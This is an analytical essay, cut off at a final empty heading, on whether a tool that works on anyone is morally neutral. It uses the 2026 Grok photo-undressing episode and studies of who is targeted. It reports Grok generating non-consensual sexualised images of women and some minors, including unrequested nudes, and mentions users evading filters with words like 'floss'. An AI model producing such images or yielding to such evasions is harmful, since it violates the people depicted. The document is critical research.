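# Is a tool that works on anyone morally neutral when its harms fall mostly on some?

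## The argument that a tool is neutral because it works on anyone

A content-neutral capability is a function that performs the same operation whatever or whoever the user applies it to. Examples include cropping a photograph and changing the clothes of the person in it, which a user can do without that person's name or permission. Developers and users often conclude that such a capability is morally neutral, and that the person who picked the picture is responsible for any harm that results. This is the neutrality argument. It is hardest to defend for non-consensual sexualised images, which are sexualised pictures of real people made or altered without their consent, because the people in them are mostly women and girls.

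The best-known statement of this argument dates from January 2026, when Grok, the AI system inside the social network X, was altering photographs of women on request and posting the results publicly. On 3 January, an X user called DogeDesigner answered the complaints by saying that blaming Grok was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad", and added, "A pen doesn't decide what gets written. The person holding it does." BestMediaInfo reproduced the post in *Grok users creating illegal content will face consequences, says Musk*. Elon Musk, who owns X and heads xAI, which makes Grok, replied that people who made illegal content with Grok would face "the same consequences" as people who uploaded it. X's safety team repeated the warning for anyone "using or prompting" Grok but announced no change to Grok itself, as Belanger (2026) noted in *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes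 announced* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material).

### What users asked Grok to do

*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026), a set of findings under Canada's private-sector privacy law, traces how Grok's photo editing developed during 2025. From about April, a user could ask @Grok, an account that xAI runs on X, to edit a picture in a public thread. In July, xAI moved to a model called Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving the face from the original photograph. On 23 and 24 December, it put an "Edit Image" button on pictures across X, including other people's. Musk advertised image editing on 25 December with a video in which a user adds two children to a photograph of a couple. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) pointed out that the person in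 the picture gets no notice and no chance to refuse.

Users then began asking Grok to edit photos to show people in bikinis. The trend started with famous people, according to PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women's Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026), and Musk joined in by asking Grok to put him in one and replying "Perfect" to the result. Users soon did the same to women with no public role. On New Year's Eve, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself in a red dress with her cat, and the next day she found strangers asking Grok to strip her to a bikini. She assumed it would not work, but it did.

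Reuters, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026), reviewed ten minutes of public requests on 2 January and found 102 attempts to edit images to put the subjects in bikinis. Most targeted young women, but a few targeted men and one targeted a monkey. Users who picked a woman typically wanted the most revealing outfit possible. One asked for "a very transparent mini-bikini" and, after getting a flesh-coloured two-piece, wanted it "clearer & more transparent".

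X restricted the feature in stages from 8 January, but the company has continued to blame users when answering to regulators and courts. It told the Canadian commissioner that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports that xAI argued in a Dutch court that it could not stop all abuse and should not pay for what malicious users do; it lost. The latest case is in London, where Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing over sexualised images of her. In its defence, dated 29 October 2026, the company says it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) (SpaceXSI is xAI's current name). Asato says the company "claims it is a neutral bystander".

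### The argument in four steps

Nobody in that dispute wrote the whole argument down. The pen post supplies a beginning and the warnings to users supply most of an end. With the missing parts filled in, it runs:

1. The capability performs the same operation on any subject.
2. What performs the same operation on any subject treats no group worse than another.
3. What treats no group worse than another is morally neutral, and any wrong belongs to the users who choose the targets.
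4. So the developer need not weigh how the harm falls across groups.

Step 1 is a claim about software that can be tested. The Ynetnews headline "Grok can put a bikini on anything" is a short version of it. Step 2 is a claim about what it means to treat a group worse. Step 3 contains two claims, one about when a thing is neutral and one about who is to blame, and a person can accept either without the other. Step 4 applies the argument to a developer's work. A company that accepts it may still ban abuse and punish abusers, as X does, but it will not change the design based on who is abused.

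### Three things "neutral" can mean

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the word "neutral", which people use for at least three properties. They may call a tool neutral because it does the same thing to every input, because nobody who built or released it wanted to harm a particular group, or because its harm falls on different groups at about the same rate. A tool can have any one of these properties without the others.

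Suppose a man who wants female politicians out of public life releases a photo editor that can make anyone appear naked. It works the same way on photographs of men and women, but his purpose is hostile, and if users do what he expects, the harm will fall mostly on women.

Or suppose a developer with no such purpose trains an image editor on pictures from the web in which nearly all the people in underwear are women. The editor undresses women convincingly but produces only a blur when given a picture of a man. Nobody meant to target women, yet the tool works better on them and harms them more often.

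A tool can also have equal effects, if only by accident, even when it works selectively and its maker's intent is vicious. If somebody builds an app that accepts only photographs of women, in order to humiliate them, and no one downloads it, the app harms women and men equally because it harms no one.

Uniform operation and equal effects can even conflict. Suppose an image editor receives 1,000 requests to undress women and 100 to undress men, each about a different person, and a filter stops half of each group. Then 500 women and 50 men end up in pictures they never agreed to. To reduce the number of women to 50, the filter would have to stop 95 per cent of the requests about women and still only half of those about men, so it would no longer treat every picture the same way. These figures are invented, but the same conflict arises whenever demand is lopsided, unless the filter stops every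 request.

The people arguing about Grok were often talking about different properties. DogeDesigner's pen comparison was about uniform operation. X and xAI were talking about intent when they told the Canadian commissioner that they never intended to generate sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. The women who complained were talking about effects. All of them could be right at once, which is why the inferences from one property to another matter so much.

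### The argument at its strongest

The comparison with pens deserves a better defence than DogeDesigner gave it. People use pens to write threats, forgeries and obscene letters. If women receive most of the obscene letters, that is a reason to go after the men who write them, and nobody thinks pen makers should have counted how many went to women. A camera is closer to Grok because it captures a real person's likeness, and the same answer seems right: if voyeurs mostly photograph women, the voyeurs should be prosecuted. General photo software is closer still. Long before Grok, anyone with enough patience could paste a colleague's face onto a naked body with the same tools used to repair a torn wedding picture.

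These products have a wide range of ordinary uses, a maker who doesn't intend to harm anyone, and harms that come about only through a user's own decision. A careful defender will claim neutrality only for tools like that. They include a general-purpose image editor, even though altering photographs of real people is one of its many uses, but not an undressing app, which is built mainly to make clothed people appear nude. DiResta and Szóka (2026), who are critics of Musk, acknowledge in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability* that Grok and X have "extensive expressive uses beyond nudification", which a ban on the apps would also block. Whether Grok's image tool belongs with the general-purpose editors is disputed. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Reuters that the group had warned the previous August that the tool was "essentially a nudification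 tool waiting to be weaponized".

Another argument for neutrality appeals to fairness to women. A developer who wants to even out the harm may have to work out the sex of the person in each photograph and refuse more often when she is a woman. A woman who wants to see herself in a swimsuit before buying it would then be refused a picture that a man would get. A developer can reject this approach without being callous, because treating people alike regardless of sex is a respectable rule. The neutrality argument gets some of its appeal from that rule.

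Some abuse fits the argument very well. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man over child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, writes that this is apparently the first suit an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. According to the summary in Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot*, the complaint alleges that he opened accounts under false identities and kept reworking his prompts to get past Grok's filters. If that is what happened, most people will blame him much more than xAI.

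### Where the maker of an image editor decides

A prompt-driven image editor is a statistical model that has learned which visual patterns go with which words from a very large collection of pictures with descriptions. Given a photograph and a typed instruction, it computes a new picture, roughly keeping what the instruction leaves alone and redrawing the rest. If it undresses a woman in a photograph, it invents a body and attaches her face to it. The maker shapes the result at several points, which Salvaggio (2026) sets out in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*. The maker chooses the training data; OpenAI used image recognition to remove pornography from the data for its DALL-E generator. It writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the software adds to every user's request. It can have the software rewrite the request without showing the user. It can filter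 requests for forbidden words or aims, and check finished pictures before anyone sees them. It also decides where the picture goes.

A pen has none of these settings, and there is some evidence of how xAI set Grok's. Grok had filters on requests and outputs. Salvaggio points out that it labelled some pictures as unsafe for work and then published them behind a click, when the same check could have blocked them. In Grok's public system prompt, xAI wrote that the words "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that a person was under age. In their pleadings, Asato's lawyers also allege instructions to "assume good intent" and to apply "no restrictions on adult sexual content", according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). xAI denies liability. Grok's answers to requests in public threads were public by default, whereas Photoshop users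 have to publish their pictures themselves.

Belanger also objects to the comparison with a pen on grounds that do not depend on any of xAI's choices. A pen puts down what the hand writes, while an image generator can return different pictures for the same words, and in August 2025 Grok produced nudes of Taylor Swift that the user had not asked for. A defender can reply that a cheap camera also gives surprising results, but this reply is more convincing for a blurred picture than for an unrequested nude.

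### What a critic has to show

To refute step 1, that the capability does the same thing to any subject, a critic needs evidence about outputs. The best evidence would come from sending the editor identical requests with matched photographs of men and women, then comparing how often it complies and how much it adds that nobody asked for. Reuters found at least 21 cases in which Grok fully complied with such requests about women and seven in which it partly did, but gave no matching figure for men. Asato's claim also lacks a comparison with men. Her filing describes a video in which men assault her, with details that no user had requested, such as the pulling up of her clothes. This is damning evidence about Grok, but it doesn't show whether Grok would have done the same to a male politician. Refuting step 1 would also do little for the critic, because a developer could retrain the model until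 it undressed men just as readily, and the rest of the argument would stand.

According to step 2, a tool that performs the same operation on everyone treats no one worse. The obvious reply is that the same edit can amount to different acts. Grok edited Musk's picture in roughly the same way as Yukari's, but he had asked for it and was amused, while she told Reuters of "feeling shame for a body that is not even mine". DiResta and Szóka attribute the difference to consent, and they are right about these two people. But consent does not yet show a difference between two groups, since a man whom strangers undress with the tool has not consented either. To show that the tool treats one group worse, the critic has to hold that how a tool treats a group includes what its maker can foresee happening to that group, without making every pen maker complicit in every obscene letter.

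Step 3's claim that equal treatment is neutral is the easiest part of the argument to refute. An editor that humiliated men and women in exactly equal numbers would treat neither group worse, but it would still be harmful. Step 3's other claim, that the wrong belongs to users, is stronger, because users did choose the targets. To answer it, the critic must show that the maker is also to blame because its own choices about data, instructions and filters made the abuse easier, and it knew or should have known this. The Canadian commissioner reasoned this way. Users typed the prompts, but the two companies had developed the tool, hosted it and run it as a business, and xAI had rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk in its own privacy assessment.

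Someone could grant everything up to this point and still reject step 4. The users' guilt would permit a developer to ignore who gets hurt only if developers didn't need to consider harms that aren't their fault. Road engineers don't cause speeding, but they still want to know which bends need crash barriers. The critic doesn't have to dispute xAI's innocence, but does need to establish two more modest points. The first is that knowing where abuse falls helps a developer prevent it. That is easy to believe: xAI's filters looked for words such as "child", users got round the safeguards with words such as "floss", and a team that had studied what people ask of photographs of women might have anticipated requests for swimwear. The second is that acting on this knowledge would not burden legitimate users too much. That depends on how many people have an honest reason to change the clothes in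 a photograph of a real woman, and on whether a filter can tell them from the rest.

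## Whom image manipulation targets, and how to measure the imbalance

Writers on non-consensual sexualised images usually give the share of victims who are women, which is about 81 per cent for Grok. A developer cannot tell from this share alone how much more dangerous an image editor is for women than for men. If 81 per cent of the photographs available to edit showed women, abusers who picked photographs at random would produce the same figure. Measuring the imbalance requires comparing the victims with the exposed population, the people who could have become victims. This comparison gives the relative risk, which is the rate of harm in one group divided by the rate in another.

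### From a share of victims to a relative risk

Suppose that N people are exposed and V of them become victims. Women make up a share p of the exposed people and a share s of the victims. The rate of harm among women is then sV / pN, and the rate among men is (1 − s)V / (1 − p)N. Dividing the women's rate by the men's removes V and N and leaves:

relative risk = [s / (1 − s)] / [p / (1 − p)]

With s = 0.81, the numerator is 0.81 / 0.19, or 4.3 female victims for each male one. If women are half of the exposed population, the denominator is 1 and a woman's risk is 4.3 times a man's. If women are only 35 per cent of it, the denominator falls to 0.54 and the relative risk rises to about 7.9, even though the pictures and victims are the same.

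It is often hard to say who is exposed. Grok could edit almost any photograph on X, so one could count everybody whose picture might be posted there. That is close to the whole population, so p is about a half. One could also count only people who post pictures of themselves on X. If most of them are men, p is lower, and the same abuse means a higher risk for each woman who posts. A third option is to count the people whose photographs users actually bring to Grok. Most of those are women, so p is higher and the relative risk is lower. The second count suits a woman deciding whether to post a holiday photograph, and the third suits an engineer studying what users ask for once they have chosen a photograph.

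The formula doesn't require the total number of victims, which nobody knows. Because it leaves that number out, the relative risk doesn't show how common the abuse is. The ratio would be 4.3 if the abuse reached 43 of every 100 women and 10 of every 100 men, and also if it reached 43 of every 100 million women and 10 of every 100 million men.

### Women and men in Grok's pictures

The shares for a worked example come from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the non-profit AI Forensics. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok generated on X between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, without selecting them by content. Bouchaud then used Google's Gemini model to classify whether each image showed a person, whether that person looked like a woman or a man, and whether they were in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. A person appeared in 94 per cent of the images. Of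 those images, 74 per cent showed women and 55 per cent showed somebody in minimal attire. Women accounted for 81 per cent of the people in minimal attire.

So out of 1,000 images that showed a person, about 740 showed women. About 550 showed minimal attire, and about 446 of those showed women. If everyone else was a man, the numbers are:

| Out of 1,000 images showing a person | Women | Men | Ratio |
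|---|---|---|---|
| All | 740 | 260 | 2.8 |
| In minimal attire | 446 | 104 | 4.3 |
| In other clothing | 294 | 156 | 1.9 |
| Share in minimal attire | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |

The imbalance of 4.3 to 1 is the product of 2.8 and 1.5. Grok made 2.8 pictures of women for every picture of a man, and a woman in its pictures was 1.5 times as likely as a man to be in minimal attire. The formula also gives 1.5 when the exposed population is the people in Grok's pictures, with p = 0.74. The 55 per cent cancels out of the calculation.

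Many users picked a woman's photograph in order to undress her, so the undressing is part of why women outnumber men. Among the pictures of people in other clothing, the ratio is only 1.9. A defender of the neutrality argument might prefer the 1.5 and treat the 2.8 as a fact about which photographs people like to edit, but a developer who reported only the 1.5 would be adjusting away some of the abuse.

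Bouchaud gives only the women's share, so the table counts everyone else as a man. If Gemini could not decide in some cases, there were fewer men and the ratio of 4.3 is too low. Gemini also judged gender from appearance, which is a rough guide. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got the same fractions, but only about half of those would have shown minimal attire, too few to tell 81 per cent from 75. At 75 per cent, the ratio would be 3 to 1.

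Minimal attire also does not prove a lack of consent. Some people asked for a bikini picture of themselves, as Musk did, and some of the people in the images may be invented. But self-portraits were probably a small share of the images. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, nearly all of them replies, and in 97.5 per cent of cases the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. That figure covers questions to Grok as well as requests for images.

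*Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British research organisation, counts requests with a different method and gets a result close to Bouchaud's. In a single hour on 7 January 2026, CIR found 1,168 requests to edit pictures of women and 457 to edit pictures of men, so women were the subject of 72 per cent. CIR classed 98 per cent of the requests about women as sexualised, against 66 per cent of those about men. That makes about 1,145 sexualised requests about women and 302 about men, a ratio of 3.8. This ratio is again the product of two factors, since there were 2.6 times as many requests about women, and those requests were 1.5 times as likely to be sexualised.

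The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because CIR had to search by keyword, so its sample consists of requests that already looked abusive. Keywords for women's underwear will also tend to find requests about women. The sample does show how much the imbalance depends on the definition of harm. The other third of the requests about men were often meant to humiliate them, for example by making them look fat, childish or feminine. If every degrading edit counts as a harm, the imbalance in the hour CIR sampled is 2.6 to 1 instead of 3.8 to 1.

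Two larger estimates were mainly meant to establish how many sexualised pictures Grok had made. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in their *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran 525,000 of the images through one AI model that looked for women and another that looked for sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. They did not look for men, so their figure cannot be used to measure the imbalance between women and men.

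The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning organisation that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. CCDH classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which scales up to about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sampling error is less than one percentage point, so any serious error would have to come from the classification. CCDH's definition of sexualised included swimwear, sexual positions and fluids meant to look sexual. An AFP report on SpaceDaily pointed out that CCDH did not say how many of the people shown had consented.

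All of these estimates are similar for women. Bouchaud's percentages imply that about 42 per cent of all Grok's images showed women in minimal attire. Conger and colleagues found at least 41 per cent. CCDH's estimate included almost two million images of women, according to The Independent, or a little over 40 per cent of all images. The estimates for everyone else differ. In Bouchaud's sample, about 10 per cent of all images showed men in minimal attire, whereas about a million of CCDH's three million images, or more than 20 per cent of all images, were not counted as images of women. If all of those showed men, the imbalance in CCDH's sample would be only about 2 to 1. They probably include children, groups and people whose sex the software could not determine, but this is a guess.

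The most careful study of Grok, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), covers a later and quieter period, from 19 February to 27 March 2026. It gathered about two million public conversations with Grok and analysed the 50,041 in which Grok had made an image that could still be retrieved. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had supplied it. One researcher read all the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, so more than four in ten were false alarms. The confirmed cases make up 3.05 per cent of the 50,041 conversations, or 2.94 per cent without the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

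Feminine-presenting people were 80.9 per cent of the targets, almost the same as the share of women in Bouchaud's sample. This is better evidence than Bouchaud's, because Fontana and colleagues looked only at abusive requests, and the model agreed with human annotators about gender presentation in 99.5 per cent of a test sample. Fontana and colleagues' 3 per cent is not comparable with the earlier figures of 41 or 65 per cent, because they used a much narrower definition, so it cannot show whether X's January restrictions worked.

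### Targets away from Grok

The imbalance is much larger on services where people put some effort into making sexualised pictures. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied image generators that anyone can download and run on their own computer. A user can teach one of these models a particular person's face with about 20 photographs and 15 minutes of computing. Among 15,349 versions of two popular model families on the sites Hugging Face and Civitai, the researchers found 2,083 made to depict an identifiable person. Judging by the names, 2,008 of those people were women, 74 were men and one was non-binary. Civitai users had downloaded the models of women about 1.46 million times and the models of men about 24,000 times.

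Hawkins and colleagues counted models, each of which can produce any number of pictures. Only 257 of the 2,083 had names that suggested sexual use, so the 96 per cent is a share of deepfake models in general, not of sexual ones. Makers have a reason to avoid such names, since Civitai forbids suggestive depictions of real people. Still, some of these models will have been used for harmless fan art.

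The evidence in AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) is closer to actual abuse. AI Forensics examined popular image editors on Hugging Face and set up its own to see what users would ask for. Of the requests, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of those were meant to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Women made up 95 per cent of the targets. Most of the 20 commercial undressing websites in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* also explicitly offer to undress women rather than people in general.

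The counts become easier to compare as ratios:

| Source | What the researchers counted | Women's share | Relative risk if p = 0.5 | Relative risk if p = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIR | Sexualised requests to Grok | 79% | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Fontana and colleagues | People in abusive Grok edits | 80.9% | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| Bouchaud | Grok images in minimal attire | 81% | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| AI Forensics | Sexualising requests on Hugging Face | 95% | 19 | 35 |
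| Hawkins and colleagues | Models of identifiable people | 96% | 27 | 50 |

At 81 per cent, women outnumber men by about 4 to 1, and at 95 per cent by 19 to 1. One plausible reason for the gap is that people use Grok in public, where some of the edits are jokes. Donald Trump was among the three people whom Fontana and colleagues most often identified by name, with 20 conversations against 28 each for the singer Billie Eilish and the actress Sydney Sweeney, and Musk was also high on the list. Fewer people will train a model at home to make fun of a politician. If this is right, the overall figures for Grok understate how strongly its abusers prefer women when their purpose is sexual, but nobody has sorted the requests by motive.

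The same studies differ widely on how many targets are famous. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected media from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people posted photographs and asked others to make sexual pictures from them. Between 27 January and 8 March 2026 they identified 24,105 such images and videos, of which 55.8 per cent showed non-celebrities. The share was 4.7 per cent in earlier research, and Cui and colleagues conclude that the practice has moved from public figures to ordinary people.

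The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. Much of the earlier research dealt with MrDeepFakes, a website that accepted only celebrities as targets, while 4chan had no such rule. Some of the rise from 4.7 to 55.8 per cent must come from this difference in rules. The software that sorted celebrities from others correctly classified only 88 of 100 test images, so the true share could be from about 44 to 68 per cent. These are also shares of files, so one woman in 50 videos counts 50 times. Even at 44 per cent, though, thousands of files would show people with no public profile.

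Fontana and colleagues estimate that private individuals made up 22.7 per cent of the people targeted with Grok, but their model chose the right category of public role in only 52 per cent of test cases, often confusing private people with those who make a living online. They treat the figure as a minimum. Whatever the true share, anyone whose photograph another person can obtain is exposed, famous or not.

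### Counting members of parliament

In a parliament, the population at risk is known because membership is public. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, a study for the German think tank Agora Digital Transformation, searched for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union on 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or intrusive photographs of women. The search, in July 2026, linked 138 women and nine men to such material, or one woman in 14 and one man in 500. Saliou (2026), in *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques*, gives the rate for women as 7.3 per cent, which implies that about 1,890 of the members, or 32 per cent, were women.

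These figures replace the guess in the formula. Women are 94 per cent of the victims, or about 15 for each man, but hold only 32 per cent of the seats, so the relative risk is about 32. Shultz's statistical model, which also accounts for age, migration background, prominence, political leaning and national law, gives an odds ratio of 33. An odds ratio is close to a relative risk when the harm is uncommon. The two results are so similar that differences in age or seniority between male and female members can explain little of the gap. Among women, however, ministers and party leaders were considerably more exposed than others.

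The ratio of 33 is based on only nine men, so it would fall by half if the search had missed another nine. The search also covered websites devoted to intrusive pictures of women, where few men will appear. Shultz did check for accidental hits by searching for 100 invented names, and the only matches were seven with real adult performers.

"Linked to such material" also doesn't always mean that someone appeared in a fake picture. Eight of the nine men appeared only in search results whose pages Shultz could no longer find. In *Targeted and Ignored*, a follow-up on the European Parliament, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for all 720 members and linked 46 women and four men to them. That is about one in six of the women, and implies a relative risk of about 18. But only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another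 22 were on "gateway pages", which put a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to an undressing app. Other hits were leftovers in Google's index, and some of those may never have led to a picture, because websites use politicians' names to attract searches.

If only the eight confirmed depictions count, there are no male victims, and the formula fails because it would divide by zero. One could more honestly skip the ratio and report that the risk to women was eight in about 276 and that no male victims were found. This also shows how rare confirmed harm was among the people searched for, even if the threat extends to many more of them.

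### Surveys in which men report as much abuse, or more

When researchers ask people about their own experience, the imbalance disappears and sometimes reverses. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. In that survey, 22.7 per cent of men and 22.3 per cent of women said that someone had taken, made, stolen, shared or threatened to share a sexual image of them without permission since they turned 18. On digitally altered sexual images, the question closest to image editing, 9.4 per cent of men and 6.6 per cent of women reported being victims.

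Other surveys have found the same pattern. Umbach and colleagues cite an earlier study by some of the same researchers in which 1.2 per cent of people said someone had made a sexual deepfake of them, and men again reported it more often. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) describes a 2022 survey by Flynn and colleagues in which 14.1 per cent of respondents said someone had created, distributed or threatened to distribute altered images of them, with higher overall rates among men.

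Someone who accepts the neutrality argument can use these surveys to deny that the harm is concentrated at all. There are several reasons why a count of pictures and a survey of people would disagree, and they need to be considered before accepting that denial.

A survey of victims and a count of images can give opposite results, because one person may appear in many images. Suppose that 100 men each appear in one fake picture and 50 women each appear in ten. Men are then two-thirds of the victims, but women are in 500 of the 600 pictures, or 83 per cent. None of the Grok studies has published the number of different people in its pictures, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the same people appearing repeatedly. Repetition cannot explain all of it, because Shultz counted people and still found a large imbalance.

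Surveys also miss victims who don't know what has happened to them. Somebody whose face is on 4chan or in a downloadable model may never find out. Shultz found the politicians by searching for them, so the count did not depend on what they knew. If women are more often the targets of strangers who make pictures for their own use, women will be more likely than men to answer no because they don't know they are victims.

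The two methods also look at different kinds of abuse. Nearly half of the perpetrators in the survey were the victims' current or former partners, and much of their abuse would have happened in private. The altered images could include crude jokes among friends. One Australian man told the researchers that his case was "army boys who were having a laugh". Men were more likely than women to find the experience funny or flattering. Women were more likely to feel humiliated, depressed or afraid, 1.7 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health, and twice as likely to report other abuse by the same person.

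Careless answers may also matter. The 2.8-percentage-point difference between men and women on altered images would disappear if the share who ticked the wrong box were that much higher among men. Umbach and colleagues removed people who answered too quickly and read the written answers by hand, which reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out. The survey also predates Grok's image editing by more than two years.

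The counts of requests and pictures are more useful to a developer of a public image editor, because they record what people do with such a tool. The surveys are better evidence about abuse between people who know each other, and they show that it is not rare for men to be victims. A safeguard that protected only women would have missed 19 per cent of the people targeted in the study by Fontana and colleagues.

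Sexual extortion is the clearest case in which a count of public pictures would mislead. An extortionist threatens to publish a sexual image unless the victim pays or complies, and the threat works only while the image stays private. In the survey, 15.7 per cent of men and 14.5 per cent of women had received a threat to share such an image, and Umbach and colleagues list several earlier studies in which men also reported more threats. The researchers asked only about events after the age of 18, so their survey cannot show how often extortionists target boys. Samples of Grok's public posts cannot show this either, so a developer cannot conclude from the absence of boys in them that boys are safe.

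*Behind the Deepfake* cites a finding that 61 per cent of the non-pornographic deepfakes on YouTube target men, including politicians and businessmen. The same tool can thus target mostly men in one use and mostly women in another, and a single figure for all deepfakes would combine the two.

### Who makes the requests

Most of the people who ask for these pictures appear to be men. Bouchaud used profile pictures and first names to estimate the gender of users who had asked Grok for images. A face appeared in 30 per cent of the profile pictures, and 83 per cent of those faces looked male. Among the 27 per cent of user names that included a recognisable first name, a similar share had a typically male one. The estimate includes people who asked for harmless images and leaves out the majority whose profiles gave no clue to their gender.

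The imbalance here also depends on how many men and women use the platform. If 65 per cent of X's users were men, a male user would be about 2.7 times as likely as a female user to ask Grok for an image, rather than the five times calculated from the raw share. In the survey by Umbach and colleagues, 57 per cent of victims said the perpetrator was a man and 31 per cent said it was a woman, a much smaller majority than in any of the online counts.

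A few people are responsible for much of the abuse. The 1,526 cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed came from 839 users, or 4.2 per cent of those who requested images. Of these users, 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56 per cent of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20 per cent, about 34 each in the sample alone. Hawkins and colleagues found that one user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models on Civitai, and the most active producer in the 4chan study made 780 items.

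This makes the shares of victims less certain than the sample sizes suggest. If the nine most active Grok users had targeted only women, women would make up about 76 per cent of everyone else's targets instead of 81, and the ratio would be about 3 to 1. Such a group can also change its habits or leave the platform, which would change the imbalance. Still, a few heavy users are unlikely to account for the whole pattern, since the women's share was about the same in two samples from different months, with different definitions and very different volumes of abuse.

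### Age, race and religion

The women in Grok's pictures looked younger than the men. In Bouchaud's sample, the women's median apparent age was 22.5, against 31.5 for the men, and 92 per cent of the women looked under 30, against 40 per cent of the men. In the survey by Umbach and colleagues, about a third of adults under 35 reported having been victims of abuse, roughly twice the rate among older people. LGBTQ+ respondents reported it nearly twice as often as others, 38.5 per cent against 20.5, with almost no difference between LGBTQ+ men and women.

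The counts of children vary widely between studies. Gemini classified 2 per cent of the images in Bouchaud's sample as showing people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. In CCDH's sample, 101 of the 20,000 images were sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000 across X. With only 101 such images, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. AI Forensics found that minors were the targets of 6.7 per cent of the attempts it recorded on Hugging Face to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Software that estimates age from faces will often be wrong about people near 18, so the totals are less reliable than the individual images that researchers examined.

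Much less is known about race and religion. Umbach and colleagues mention several earlier surveys in which members of racial and ethnic minorities reported higher rates of some kinds of image abuse, including threats. Shultz tried to guess politicians' migration background from their names, but warned that this was difficult across so many countries. The best evidence on Grok is Tenbarge's WIRED article, *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs*. WIRED reviewed 500 images from 6 to 9 January and found that in about 5 per cent, users had made Grok remove a woman's religious or cultural clothing or dress her in it. Saris and modest Islamic dress were the most common.

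Five per cent of 500 is about 25 pictures, and nobody knows what share of the women whose photographs users could have edited wore a hijab or a sari. Without that share, p, we can't calculate a relative risk. The finding does show that users sometimes picked a woman for her religion or ethnicity as well as her sex. Users also targeted men on these grounds. CIR found that requests based on racial or ethnic caricature, such as making a man look like a terrorist, were more often about men than about women.

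Counts of nudity and swimwear will miss many of these edits. If Grok removes a woman's headscarf and leaves her in a long dress, a classifier that detects bare skin will not flag the picture, although she may feel as exposed as another woman would in a bikini. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who campaigns against online abuse, told Tenbarge that such pictures may also fall outside the criminal definitions of image-based sexual abuse. To find them, a developer would have to compare the edited picture with the original and check what the user had removed.

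## Whether the tool itself is neutral

The neutrality argument starts from the factual claim that the tool performs the same operation on any subject. This is false of some tools. DeepNude, a 2019 app that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, could not produce a naked man. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites an early study's explanation that the maker had trained the app only on pictures of women. DeepNude's more than 95,000 active users chose whose photographs to upload, but the maker's choice of training data had already determined which sex the app could undress.

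### Undressing apps sold for use on women

Undressing apps have multiplied since then, and nearly all still advertise that they undress women. Cassidy Gibson and colleagues, in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, gathered the names of undressing websites from campaign groups and "top apps" articles until no new ones turned up. Of the 24 they found, 20 were still online in July 2024. They went through each of these page by page, as a customer would, and recorded its wording, pictures, features and prices. Two of them examined the first ten sites separately and mostly recorded the same things (Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

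Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in women. Seventeen showed women in some state of undress on the first page. Men appeared on three of those pages, only as body parts in a sex scene, never with a face. Fourteen sites mentioned only women or girls in their text, with phrases such as "girl of your dreams". Culture Reframed's *There Are No Limits* summarises Williams (2025), a study of 29 undressing apps which found that most displayed only women, who were white or Asian and in their late teens or early twenties.

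Gibson and colleagues did not upload any photographs, because they thought it wrong to give these companies pictures of real people. They could therefore report what the sites advertise, but not what happens to a picture of a man. Some of the models behind the sites may undress men well. If so, the software performs the same operation on everyone, although its owners sell it for use on women.

### What Grok's "spicy" setting did to women and to men

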